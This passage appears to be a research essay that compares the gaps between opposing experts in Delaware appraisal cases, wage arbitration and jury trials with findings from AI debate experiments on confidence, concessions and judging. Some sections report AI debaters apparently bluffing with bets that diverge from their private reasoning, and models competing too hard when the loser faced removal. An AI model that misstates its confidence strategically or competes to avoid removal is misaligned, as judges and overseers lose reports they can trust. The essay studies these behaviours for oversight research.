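The trial opinion, *In re: Appraisal of Dell Inc.* (Laster, 2016), attributes most of the gap to the experts' forecasts of future cash. The directors had hired the Boston Consulting Group, which prepared two forecasts, one assuming Dell achieved 25% of its planned cost savings and the other 75%. Cornell averaged them, then blended the result with a forecast the buyers had given their banks, to which he added another $1 billion in savings. Hubbard used only the 25% forecast and lowered it to reflect newer figures on computer sales. He also subtracted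 about $10 billion from the company's cash for working capital, taxes and other items, a deduction of about $5.80 a share, and Laster accepted less than half of it.

Some assumptions worked against the expert's own side. Cornell assumed that Dell's cash flows would grow at 1% a year in the long run, and Hubbard assumed 2%. At the judge's discount rate of 9.46%, the higher growth rate adds about 13% to the value of the distant cash flows, so each expert picked the rate that hurt his client. Either they weren't choosing every number to favour their clients, or they saw some value in looking reasonable.

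The range of defensible values was also wide before anyone hired an expert for the trial. In October 2012, before there was a deal to dispute, JPMorgan gave Dell's directors discounted cash flow valuations that ran from $9.50 to $27.00 a share, depending on the forecast. That range came from a single adviser with no lawsuit to win, and it was even wider than the later gap between the experts. Real uncertainty could explain why such different figures were available, but not why the shareholders' expert gave one near the top and the company's expert gave one near the bottom.

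Laster rejected the assumptions he found unsupported and was left with two realistic forecasts. One, which he thought slightly cautious, gave $16.43, and the other, which he thought slightly optimistic, gave $18.81. He had no reason to prefer either, so he awarded their average, $17.62. The two forecast values are $2.38 apart, only 15% of the original gap. This difference is perhaps the closest measure of answer uncertainty in the case, although it leaves out any doubt about the inputs Laster had fixed.

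It also leaves out the possibility that Laster was wrong to rely on such models at all. The buyers had paid $13.75 a share. Laster thought a competitor such as HP would have bought Dell if it had been worth $28.61, but that the sale price could still have been a few dollars too low. In 2017 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed his decision in part. Stout's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dell Appraisal Ruling* recounts that the justices held the evidence of a fair and open sale was too strong for Laster to deny the sale price heavy weight. They added that the market isn't always the best indicator of value.

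How far each expert pushed the valuation depends on which of these figures is closest to the truth. If the trial award was right, Cornell's error was a little more than twice Hubbard's. If the deal price was right, Cornell was $14.86 a share too high, Hubbard was $1.07 too low, and the midpoint of their estimates was 50% above the true value.

### Other companies, and what an award is worth

A dispute over the cinema chain Regal produced almost the same gap for a different reason. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Appraisal of Regal Entertainment Group*, the shareholders used a cash flow model to argue for $33.83. The buyer, Cineworld, argued for $18.02 by averaging the earlier share price with the deal price minus synergies (the gains that come only from combining the two businesses). The court thought any of the three methods could be reliable enough to use. It chose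 the deal price of $23.00, subtracted $3.77 for synergies and added $4.37 because a tax cut had made Regal more valuable before the deal closed.

| | Dell | Regal |
|---|---|---|
| Company's or buyer's figure | $12.68 | $18.02 |
| Shareholders' figure | $28.61 | $33.83 |
| Gap | $15.93 | $15.81 |
| Midpoint | $20.65 | $25.93 |
| Deal price | $13.75 | $23.00 |
| Trial court's award | $17.62 | $23.60 |

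Both awards were about a third of the way up from the lower figure. Broader studies suggest that courts usually land nearer the company's figure and that these two awards were, if anything, generous to shareholders. Korsmo and Myers (2017), in *Reforming Modern Appraisal Litigation*, found that shareholders' experts put the value at a median of 78% above the deal price, while companies' experts put it 16% below. The median award was 1.5% above. Cliff's 2019 Analysis Group article, cited earlier, examined 20 disputes over public companies whose buyers weren't insiders. On average, the court's figure was 16% of the way from the company's valuation to the shareholders', and in 19 of the 20 cases it was closer to the company's.

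Korsmo and Myers run a firm that invests in shareholders' claims, and Cliff has worked for companies fighting such claims, including Dell, so people with opposite interests report the same lopsided pattern. If awards are a fair guide to value, the two sides' biases don't cancel out, and a judge who split the difference would usually award shareholders too much.

Court awards may favour the side with the more extreme position. *Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models a court in which each party offers an interpretation of the evidence. As in final-offer arbitration, a more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but pays more if it does. In the model, a court that can't perfectly tell which interpretation is more likely favours the less likely and more extreme one on average. This bias disappears as evidence accumulates.

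An award is only a court's opinion, so scoring experts by their distance from it partly measures whether they used the court's preferred method. Cliff observes that companies' experts tend to rely on market evidence, and in recent years Delaware courts have too. Cornerstone Research's *Appraisal Litigation in Delaware*, which covers 43 cases, reports that the average award was 27.2% above the deal price from 2006 to 2016, but 8.4% below it from 2017, after the courts began to defer to well-run sales. The mix of cases changed as well, but an expert who always added 20% to the deal price would have been below the average award in the first period and well above it in the second.

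Courts can also reach different values from the same evidence. In the Aruba case, the trial judge settled on the average share price of $17.13, although he had calculated a deal price minus synergies of $18.20. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Appraisal Decisions* (2020) reports that the Supreme Court raised the award to $19.10, the company's own estimate of the deal price minus synergies. A court quoted by Cliff described a company's value as "not a point on a line, but a range of reasonable values".

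Settlement makes the gaps that reach a judge even less informative. Of the 100 disputed deals that Korsmo and Myers followed, 81 settled and only 16 went to trial. They point out that failure to settle is itself evidence that the two sides honestly disagree. Parties whose estimates are close have little reason to pay for a trial, so the judge mostly sees cases with wide gaps, and a wide gap does little to distinguish one case from another.

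Some variation remains, and it is what one would expect if wider gaps reflected greater uncertainty. Cornerstone Research compared valuations of public and private companies. For public companies, the median valuation was 45% above the deal price for shareholders' experts and 13% below it for companies' experts. For the 12 private companies, the figures were 96% above and 16% below. Private companies are harder to value because they have no share price, so the wider gap may well reflect real doubt. But almost all of the extra distance came from the shareholders' experts, and the lack of a share price also removes the easiest way to show that an expert has gone too far.

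## What do AI debaters' positions and stated confidence reveal?

Researchers who run AI debates usually tell a model which side to defend, whereas a lawyer can look for an expert who already agrees with the client. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) also told their debaters that they were not allowed to concede. Such instructions set the distance between the debaters' positions in advance, but a judge can still look at each debater's stated confidence, concessions and persuasiveness, which vary from one debate to the next.

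### Bets that add up to more than 100%

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate six policy motions in three rounds. After writing each speech, a model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning and explained the bet.

Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates under each of four conditions. In the first, different models faced each other. In the other three, each model debated a copy of itself and was told that its opponent was equally capable. In one of these three, the models were also told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in another they could see each other's bets. The last two columns show how far the sum of the two sides' average bets exceeded 100%.

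| Condition | Average opening bet | Average closing bet | Excess at the start | Excess at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 46 points | 67 points |
| Copies, private bets | 64.1% | 75.2% | 28 points | 50 points |
| Copies told their chance was 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0 points | 14 points |
| Copies, public bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 27 points | 48 points |

When different models debated, both sides ended with bets above 75% in 37 of the 60 debates (61.7%). Prasad and Nguyen call this a logical impossibility, which is slightly too strong. Each debater had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's, and two debaters with different information can both have some reason for optimism. But over many debates, accurate bets must average 50% across the two sides, even if one model or one side of the motion has a real advantage, and that average shouldn't rise as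 both debaters hear more from their opponents.

The copies that knew their odds averaged exactly 50.0%, but this makes them look more accurate than they were, because some of the errors cancelled out. OpenAI's o3-mini bet 50% every time, while GPT-4o-mini averaged 57% and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36%.

### What the excess measures

Let *p* be the first debater's true chance of winning, and let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the amounts by which the two debaters overestimate their own chances. Then:

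- first debater's bet = *p* + *c*₁
- second debater's bet = (1 − *p*) + *c*₂
- total − 1 = *c*₁ + *c*₂
- first bet − second bet = (2*p* − 1) + (*c*₁ − *c*₂)

The true chance of winning cancels out of the total, so the excess of 46 or 67 points measures only overconfidence. A close debate and a one-sided one would produce the same excess if the debaters were equally overconfident in both. Even an accurate *p* would be the chance of persuading a judge, not the chance that the motion is a good idea.

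The results in the table support this. The six motions were the same in every condition, but the closing excess ranged from 14 to 67 points depending on the opponent and the instructions. When Prasad and Nguyen asked models in a further test to consider explicitly why their opponent could win, the average bet rose by only 3 points over the debate, from 67% to 70%. The new instructions can't have changed how uncertain the motions were.

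The excess could still be an indirect sign of uncertainty if models were more overconfident about harder questions. Prasad and Nguyen cite earlier research that found this pattern in larger models. Their own experiment can't test for it because it used only six motions, none of which has a known right answer.

The difference between the two bets is more promising, because equal overconfidence cancels out. If the debaters bet 85% and 65%, and each bet is 25 points too high, their true chances are 60% and 40%, which are still 20 points apart. But the models weren't equally overconfident. When different models debated, average opening bets ranged from 65% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 79% for a small DeepSeek model. A judge would have to know how overconfident each model tends to be and correct for it.

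Nobody knows whether the corrected difference would have predicted the winner, because Prasad and Nguyen couldn't reliably tell who had won. They used AI models as jurors, but the jurors disagreed with one another, and the same juror sometimes gave different verdicts on identical debates.

### Bluffing, and how people compare

The average bets of copies that bet publicly and copies that bet privately stayed within about a point of each other. Public bets could have differed more, since a debater might bet high to intimidate its opponent or low to avoid looking foolish.

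Prasad and Nguyen nevertheless suspected some strategic betting. They compared each bet with the model's private explanation when that explanation gave a number. In debates between copies of the same model, the two disagreed 20.4% of the time when bets were public and 17.6% when they were private. In debates between different models with private bets, they disagreed 9.4% of the time. This is weak evidence of bluffing, because the gap between the copies' public and private bets is much smaller than the gap between the two kinds of debate with private bets.

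Human debaters are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen compare their models with American college debaters, who put their chance of winning at 65% on average. At that average, two opponents' estimates add up to 130%, which is 30 points too high and close to the excess in opening bets when a model debates a copy of itself. But the students' estimates varied much more, with a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with 8 for the opening bets between different models.

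That variation matters to a judge because it limits how much the bets can reveal about who will win. Suppose the judge subtracted the average overconfidence from every bet and the corrected bets were perfectly calibrated. Bets with the models' spread would then explain only about 2.5% of the variance in who wins, compared with about half for bets with the students' spread. The students' real forecasts were surely worse than that, but they varied enough to make it possible to separate likely winners from likely losers.

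In *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance*, Meer and Van Wesep (2007) collected student debaters' estimates of their results and found that the estimates became more accurate with experience but remained overconfident. A judge can correct for a steady bias more easily than for an erratic one, so an experienced debater's confidence may be informative even if it is too high.

Debaters seem to be much less biased when asked about their side instead of their own performance. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 people at four international competitions that assign sides at random. After 15 minutes of preparation, each debater estimated how likely the proposition was to win most of the other debates on the same motion. The researchers offered prizes of up to €50 for accuracy. Proposition debaters gave estimates about 6 points higher than opposition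 debaters did. If each estimate were restated as the chance of the debater's own side winning, the two would add up to about 106%, compared with 128% for the copies' private opening bets. The payment may explain some of the difference, although raising the prize from €5 to €50 had no clear effect.

The hour of debate that followed didn't bring the two sides together. At the two competitions where debaters answered the question again afterwards, the difference between the sides went from 6.9 to 7.9 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. The debaters had been listening, since they could now name 25% more arguments for the other side.

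The debaters' political disagreements shrank. Before the debates, people whose politics favoured a motion were 4.6 points more inclined to believe facts that supported it. Afterwards, the difference was 1.4 points. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that political disagreement shrank because many people had to argue against their own politics, while the disagreement created by assigning sides survived because debating kept reinforcing it. If AI debaters behave the same way, a debate could reduce the honest disagreement a judge wants to measure and leave the disagreement created by the format.

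### Confidence in later experiments

The models that Prasad and Nguyen tested date from early 2025 or before, and their developers have since replaced them. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication with the leading models of 2026. In several later experiments, researchers asked models how confident they were in an answer, which is closer to what a judge wants to know than a bet on winning. But most of these debates were cooperative, so the models had less reason to exaggerate.

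In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of the same small model discussed difficult questions in teams. After a debate, Qwen's stated confidence was only 1.4 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, compared with 4.2 points when it reviewed its own work alone. Models from two other families showed the same pattern. In more than half of the Qwen and Ministral teams, every member stated exactly the same confidence, so a judge would have no differences in confidence to interpret.

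*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports a slightly better result for debate. On the scale Jiang used, where 0.5 is guessing, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.535 in the first round and 0.606 in the second, both of which are poor. In the second round, models that stated a confidence of 60% to 70% were right 62.9% of the time, while those that stated 90% or more were right only about 58%. A model's second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with its first-round confidence but at only 0.10 with being right, so it seems to be mostly a habit of the model, as stated uncertainty was for the central bank's forecasters.

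Debate can also leave models at least as confident as before, whether or not they change their answers. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect until they agreed. A model that gave in to its opponent usually became considerably more confident, and a model that kept its answer did not become less confident. In 577 debates, the first speaker started with a wrong answer and more than 90% confidence, then corrected the answer during the debate. Its initial confidence would have misled a judge.

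### Confidence beneath the words

If a model's statements about its confidence are unreliable, a judge could look instead at the probabilities the model produces as it writes. A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token's log-probability is the logarithm of its probability. If the tokens in a passage have high log-probabilities, the wording was predictable to the model.

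In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) tested this signal in debates about essay marks. One copy of GPT-4o-mini argued for a range of marks and a second copy looked for flaws in the argument. GPT-5-mini then rated the reasoning of both and flagged serious failures such as invented evidence.

The advocate's log-probabilities had an average correlation of 0.335 with the quality of its reasoning, compared with 0.177 for the critic's. At detecting serious failures, the advocate's log-probabilities scored 0.804 and the critic's scored 0.634, on the same scale as before. These results are more encouraging than those for stated confidence, but they come from a different task and concern the quality of an argument, not whether the answer is right.

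These correlations are also probably overstated. Keramati and colleagues summarized the log-probabilities in many ways, such as the average over the opening or the variation near the end, and reported the strongest correlation for each aspect of quality. Some of those will have been strong by chance and would be weaker on new essays.

If a judge compared the two debaters directly, the critic would usually look less sure, regardless of the essay. Through the middle of their arguments, the advocate's tokens were consistently about 5 percentage points more probable than the critic's. Keramati and colleagues suggest that supporting a position follows a more predictable path, while criticism can go in many directions. The judge would therefore need to compare each debater with others in the same role.

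Even then, log-probabilities reflect wording as well as belief. A model can assign a low probability to any one phrasing of a fact it is certain of, because there are many ways to express it, and a high probability to a stock phrase even when it is very uncertain about the claim. Keramati and colleagues plan to test whether the signal predicts correct answers to mathematical and factual questions, but have so far reported results only for essays.

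### Concessions

A concession should be more informative than a confident bet, because it hurts the debater's chance of winning. In Vaccari's model, where lying hurts the liar, an opponent who admits that a proposal is good can be trusted. Judges lose this signal when debaters are forbidden to concede, though a debater may still leave an argument unanswered. Prasad and Nguyen instructed judges to look for such omissions.

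A judge could also ask the debaters for their own views after the debate. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models from different families debate moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests. They asked each model for its view before the debate and again after ten rounds. GPT-5 changed its stated view in 54.7% of cases, DeepSeek V3.1 in 44.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. Two debaters can therefore finish fully opposed even though one of them, if asked, would give a very different view from the one it held at the start.

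Some of these changes may reflect how easily the model is swayed rather than an honest concession. GPT-5 changed its view even more often, 72.7% of the time, when another model simply pressed it with information for one side. The large differences between models also suggest this. A judge would learn more from a change of view by Claude, which changed its view less often, than from one by GPT-5.

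What a model says after a debate about its own conduct is also hard to interpret. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), the losing model faced removal from the platform. When interviewed afterwards, models often agreed that they had competed too hard, but they had been asked who was responsible for the excessive competition, which invites that answer.

### Arguing for what one believes

Irving and colleagues assumed that lies are harder to defend than the truth. If so, a debater should be more persuasive when it believes what it says, and a judge could learn something from which side argues better.

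Carro and colleagues (2025) asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) about 300 moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion. They kept the 145 questions on which each model's answer stayed the same after rewording. The models then debated one another, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winning position.

The researchers measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into a score for each player. They gave each model one rating for defending its own view and another for arguing against it. All four models had higher ratings when they defended their own view. In debates where the two sides took turns, this advantage was relatively small for o3 and Gemini but large for GPT-4o.

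This is good evidence that some positions persuade the judge more than others, but it isn't clear that the debater's belief is the reason. The four models seem to have shared many views, such as consistently putting obeying the law above keeping a promise. If the judge shared those views too, or if they were easier to defend, a model would do better on its own side even if believing in it didn't help. A cleaner test would have two equally skilled models with opposite views each argue for the same position.

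There is only weak evidence that people argue better for a side they already believe. In Schwardmann and colleagues' competitions, debaters whose earlier beliefs matched their assigned side received slightly higher marks, but the link was marginally significant.

Well-written arguments can mislead a judge who is looking for sincerity. Carro and colleagues asked a version of GPT-5 to compare individual arguments by AI debaters, without telling it which ones the debaters believed. It tended to prefer arguments that went against the debater's own view, rating them clearer, more relevant and better supported. But the debaters had won more debates when arguing for their own views, so arguments that look better individually don't necessarily win debates.

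### Swapping the sides

When debaters are assigned opposing sides, the distance between their positions is the same in every debate, so a judge can learn more from how much more persuasive one side is. But one side may be more persuasive only because it has the better debater. In Carro and colleagues' debates, o3 beat Gemini 80% of the time, although each argued both positions equally often. A single win by o3 is therefore weak evidence for the position it defended.

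Running the debate again with the sides swapped helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose models A and B debate a yes/no question many times, half of them with A arguing for yes and half with B arguing for yes. The calculation is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Let *s* be the advantage of the yes side and *d* the advantage of model A:

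- log-odds of yes winning when A argues for it = *s* + *d*
- log-odds of yes winning when B argues for it = *s* − *d*

The average of the two is *s*, and half the difference between them is *d*. These examples convert both back into percentages:

| Yes wins when A argues for it | Yes wins when B argues for it | Yes wins with equal debaters | A wins on a balanced question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
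| 90% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 60% | 71% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A judge who saw only the first column couldn't tell the first two cases apart. In the first, "yes" is much easier to defend. In the second, the question is evenly balanced and A is a much better debater.

The order of speeches also needs to be swapped. When Carro and colleagues' debaters took turns, the second speaker had a clear advantage in all but one pairing. In a separate set of debates, both models wrote at the same time, and the researchers showed the judge their arguments in both orders. Six pairs of models, two ways of assigning the sides and two orders gave 24 verdicts on each question.

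On average, 84.5% of those verdicts favoured the same position. If the judge had chosen at random, the more successful position would have received about 58%. The position therefore seems to have strongly affected the verdicts, even though the debaters differed widely in skill. This agreement varies between questions, so a judge could use it to see which ones are closely contested.

It takes many debates to measure whether one answer is easier to defend than the other. If "yes" and "no" are equally easy to defend, "yes" will still win at least 12 of 20 debates about a quarter of the time. Repeating the debate with the same models also won't correct an error they share.

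Swapping which model argues each side doesn't remove an advantage that the debate format gives one side. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, the side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time, although the researchers had tried to balance the motions. The opposition would keep this advantage whichever model took that role. The researchers could look for it by rewording each motion to propose rejecting the policy, so that the side that had opposed the policy would now support the motion.

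Even that change would not remove the influence of the judge's own opinion. Carro and colleagues suspect that their judge's existing views explain much of why it kept choosing the same positions, but they didn't measure those views beforehand. A position that wins 90% of debates after every swap may have much better evidence behind it, or the judge may have favoured it from the start. An even split can mean that the evidence is balanced or that the judge can't follow it. Both results measure how persuasive that judge finds the positions, which indicates how uncertain the answer is only if the judge responds to good evidence.

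## What do human and AI judges make of a wide gap?

How well a judge responds to evidence may depend on how far apart the two sides are. In one large experiment, professional arbitrators relied less on the parties' offers when the offers were far apart. Mock jurors who hear opposing experts tend to become more sceptical even when the evidence is sound. Researchers have not measured how the size of the gap affects the judge of an AI debate, and most of their experiments keep the gap constant.

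### How arbitrators treat distant offers

It is hard to tell from real cases how offers affect an arbitrator's award. The union and the employer base their offers on facts that the arbitrator also sees but a researcher may not, so awards could correlate with offers even if the arbitrator ignored the offers. Bazerman and Farber (1983), in *Arbitrator Decision Making*, avoided this problem by asking professional arbitrators what they would award in 25 invented wage disputes, in which the facts and the offers varied independently.

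In one dispute, a broadcasting company in fair financial health paid $8.44 an hour. Inflation was 11%, and similar contracts were raising pay by about 8%. The employer offered 1.4% and the union asked for 13.2%. The arbitrators could award any amount, and their average award was 7.9%, slightly above the 7.3% midpoint between the two positions.

Bazerman and Farber fitted a formula to the decisions of 59 arbitrators:

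- award = *g* × fair rise + (1 − *g*) × weighted average of the two offers
- *g* = 1 − exp(−0.081 − 14.4 × gap)

The fair rise is what arbitrators would award on the facts alone, and *g* is the weight they give it. The gap is a fraction, so 5 percentage points is 0.05. When the offers nearly meet, *g* is close to zero and the arbitrator relies almost entirely on the offers. As the gap widens, *g* approaches 1 and the offers lose almost all their influence. The employer's and the union's offers received almost equal weight, 47% and 53%.

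Farber and Bazerman (1984), in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, analysed a slightly larger set of responses, 1,522 decisions by 64 arbitrators. They used a straight line instead, *g* = 0.75 + 1.69 × gap. The two formulas give these weights:

| Gap between the offers | Weight on the facts, 1983 formula | Weight on the facts, 1984 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 points | 24% | 77% |
| 4.0 points | 49% | 82% |
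| 6.75 points (the average) | 65% | 86% |
| 9.5 points | 76% | 91% |
| 12.2 points | 84% | 96% |

In both formulas, the facts outweigh the offers at the average gap, and the weight on the facts rises as the gap widens. But the formulas differ on how much it rises and on whether arbitrators mainly follow the facts or the offers when the gap is small. One difference between the analyses is that the later one used a separate rule for awards that didn't fall between the two offers. Of these awards, 389 exactly matched one side's offer, and another 196 were higher than the union's or lower than the employer's.

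Arbitrators who behave this way put a limit on how much exaggeration can achieve. Suppose the facts support a rise of 6% and the employer offers 5%. Under the 1983 formula, a union that asks for 10% gets 6.74%, and one that asks for 20% gets exactly the same. Its best demand is about 14%, which brings 6.95%. If the union asks for 15% and the employer responds by cutting its offer to 2%, the award falls to 6.4%. (Bazerman and Farber print 5.1% for that last case, but their sum leaves out the offers' share of the award.)

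This doesn't show that the arbitrators took a wide gap as a sign that the fair wage was uncertain. Bazerman and Farber suggest that arbitrators may see distant offers as unreasonable, or may feel free to follow their own judgment when the parties are far from agreement. Arbitrators who want to be hired again also have a reason to respect a near-agreement. Farber and Bazerman report that New Jersey's employment commission sent the two sides a list of seven arbitrators, and each side struck three names. An arbitrator who overrode a figure that both sides had almost accepted could expect either side to strike their name from a later list.

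### Does the gap cause the discount?

Gibbons offers an explanation in which the arbitrator responds only to the quality of the parties' information. In the model described earlier, better-informed parties make offers that are closer together and also deserve more weight, so a researcher would see closer offers receiving more weight even if the arbitrator ignored the gap. For example, making the parties' private information ten times as precise narrows the gap from 3.07 to 2.62 and raises the proper weight on the midpoint from 67% to 92%.

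This could well be true of real disputes, but it can't fully explain the experiment. The researchers chose the offers, so a narrow gap didn't mean that anyone was well informed. The arbitrators must have been reacting to the offers in front of them. They may still have picked up the habit from real cases, where closer offers often come from better-informed parties. If so, they were treating the gap as a rough guide to how much the parties knew, which is sensible as long as the association holds.

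An award near the midpoint of the parties' offers is weak evidence for the common complaint that arbitrators just split the difference, because parties in equilibrium centre their offers on the award they expect. If both expect 10%, an arbitrator who awarded 10% on the facts, without looking at the offers, would seem to have split the difference exactly.

Gibbons adds that the most important part of an arbitrator's behaviour may never appear in the records. Suppose an arbitrator splits the difference between reasonable offers but would ignore or punish unreasonable ones. The parties will then always make reasonable offers, and every award will look like a mechanical compromise. For the same reason, a long run of ordinary cases can't show how a judge would respond to an unusually wide gap.

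Bloom (1988), in *Arbitrator Behavior in Public Sector Wage Disputes*, tried to settle the matter with more realistic cases. He took four actual pay disputes between New Jersey towns and their police officers, and gave different arbitrators the same facts and arguments but different offers. Each of 55 arbitrators made one award for which they could choose any amount. When the midpoint between the two offers rose by one point, the average award rose by 0.88 points. After allowing for the midpoint, the differences between the four towns explained almost none of the variation in awards. The arbitrators seemed to split the difference, although only eight of the 55 awards matched the midpoint exactly. Almost all of them justified their awards by the facts of the case, so a judge's stated reasons may not show how much the offers mattered.

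Bloom also tested whether arbitrators gave the facts more weight when the offers were further apart, and found no evidence that they did. He criticizes the earlier experiment for making the offers unrelated to the facts, so that some must have looked like typing errors. Real offers contain information, and arbitrators who are used to that may be less willing to dismiss them. But Bloom had only 55 decisions, compared with 1,500 in the earlier experiment, so he could easily have missed an effect.

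Two of his comparisons come close to isolating the effect of the gap, because the case and the midpoint stay the same. In Camden, four arbitrators who saw offers of 4% and 8% awarded 6.00% on average, while three who saw 2% and 10% awarded 4.93%. In Mahwah, widening the gap from 2 points to 4 around a midpoint of 8% lowered the average award only from 7.60% to 7.50%. If arbitrators rely more on the facts when the gap is wide, the Camden result would mean the Camden arbitrators thought the facts supported less than 6%. With so few arbitrators, the difference could just as well be chance.

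### Jurors who hear two experts

Unlike an arbitrator, who has usually seen hundreds of disputes, a juror may never have heard an expert testify before. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed contrary evidence among the traditional ways to attack shaky expert testimony. Relying on contrary evidence assumes that hearing an opposing expert makes jurors lose more trust in bad testimony than in good.

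Levett and Kovera (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence*, tested this assumption. Mock jurors read a trial transcript in which the quality of the defence expert's research varied. Some read no opposing testimony, some read standard opposing testimony from a prosecution expert, and some read opposing testimony that addressed the weaknesses in the defence expert's methods. The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general, but no better at noticing flawed research. Jurors who read either kind of opposing testimony also convicted more often.

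These jurors seem to hold a crude version of the view that experts disagree because someone pays them to. That view has some support, since experts tend to drift towards the side that hires them. But a judge who discounts sound and unsound research equally doesn't benefit when an opponent points out the difference.

Later work shows that opposing experts can have a large effect on jurors, but not that they make jurors more discerning. In *Battling to a Draw*, Mitchell and Garrett (2021) gave 1,716 adults a mock trial with fingerprint evidence. A defence expert who explained the general risk of error weakened the prosecution's case. Experts who reached their own conclusion about the print, such as that it didn't come from the defendant, weakened it more. The study compared kinds of rebuttal, so it doesn't show whether jurors would have resisted a bad rebuttal of good fingerprint evidence.

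A starting figure can influence jurors even when they don't believe it. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. In *The More You Ask For, the More You Get*, Chapman and Bornstein (1996) had mock jurors read about the same injury claim with different demands for compensation.

| Compensation demanded | Average award (approximate) |
|---|---|
| $100 | $1,000 |
| $20,000 | $36,000 |
| $5 million | $440,000 |
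| $1 billion | $490,000 |

The jurors heavily discounted the extreme demands. Raising the demand from $5 million to $1 billion increased the average award by only about a tenth. But the award still rose, whereas under the arbitrators' formula an excessive demand eventually reduces it. An exaggerated claim can therefore both widen the gap and move the award towards it, even if everyone recognizes the claim as exaggerated.

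A judge can also misread a gap when neither side exaggerates. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, told people how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Those who also read comments from one expert on each side saw less agreement among the experts and distinguished less clearly between issues with a strong consensus and issues without one. They were also less likely to think that the experts on nearly settled issues agreed enough to guide government policy.

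The readers could have ignored the two comments, since the count already showed how opinion was divided. They still gave the comments some weight, as if two opposed experts were a fair sample of the profession. The judge of a trial or debate with one speaker on each side usually has no such count, and so has even less with which to correct that impression.

### Confidence in fully opposed debates

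Judges in most AI debates also hear one speaker for each side, but they usually know that the format requires disagreement and that one of the two answers is correct. They therefore have less reason than Koehler's readers to conclude that the question is open. Their confidence shows whether constant opposition makes them cautious.

In the short-story debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single expert who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The researchers also grouped the judges' final probabilities into bands ten points wide and compared each band with how often the judges were right. The two differed by an average of 11 percentage points after debates and 17 after sessions with one expert.

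The debate judges were somewhat underconfident when they were less than 90% sure and overconfident above that. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time. In a third of their mistakes, they had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, which left no time for an opponent's reply.

Overconfidence lowered judges' scores more when they questioned a single expert. The scoring rule heavily penalized confident mistakes and deducted a little for each extra round. Judges who questioned one expert were right about three quarters of the time, but on average they scored worse than if they had said 50% at the start and stopped there.

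Those judges had no prior opinion about the stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues chose a subject on which people had strong views. They asked 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific factual claims were true. Either two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers, or one copy argued for an assigned answer.

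People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after sessions with one adviser. Both belief groups gained about seven points from debate. The formats differed most in how often people abandoned a correct answer. Among people with mainstream beliefs, this happened in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of sessions with one adviser, so hearing an opponent seems to have helped them keep their correct answers.

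The judges' confidence was less impressive, with a Brier score of 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after sessions with one adviser. A judge who had said "70%" after every debate would have scored better, at 0.21, because the judges were right about 70% of the time. In the earlier decomposition, this means that their miscalibration outweighed their resolution. Their confidence may still have helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, but anyone using it would first have had to correct for overconfidence.

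### Human judges and weaker models

Carro and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with both human and AI judges. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but this rise should be interpreted carefully because they started below chance. The researchers had deliberately recruited about half of them for holding a false belief about the general topic. Even a debate that merely left everyone guessing would have raised accuracy to about 50%.

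The percentages correspond to 38 correct judges out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards. Coin flips would produce at least 53 correct answers about 9% of the time, so this result alone is only modest evidence that the judges learned which answer was right. The result from a larger pool, which included people who later discussed the question in groups, is more convincing, with 61.3% right after the debate. Among people who instead questioned a single adviser, the share who were right fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

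Confidence was useful in this larger pool. Judgments made with a confidence of 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, and those at 85 or more were right 75% of the time. Judges were still overconfident at 85 or more, and these judgments made up only 27.6% of the total, so relying on them alone would have meant setting aside almost three quarters of the cases.

The AI judges started with much better answers and had less to gain. These are the results for judges that received no instructions about what to believe:

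| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically clear. Gemma, the smallest model in the table, fell from well above chance before the debate to no better than chance after it. This resembles the jurors' loss of trust in sound testimony, but the cause may be different. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a far stronger model, and Gemma may have been unable to follow them.

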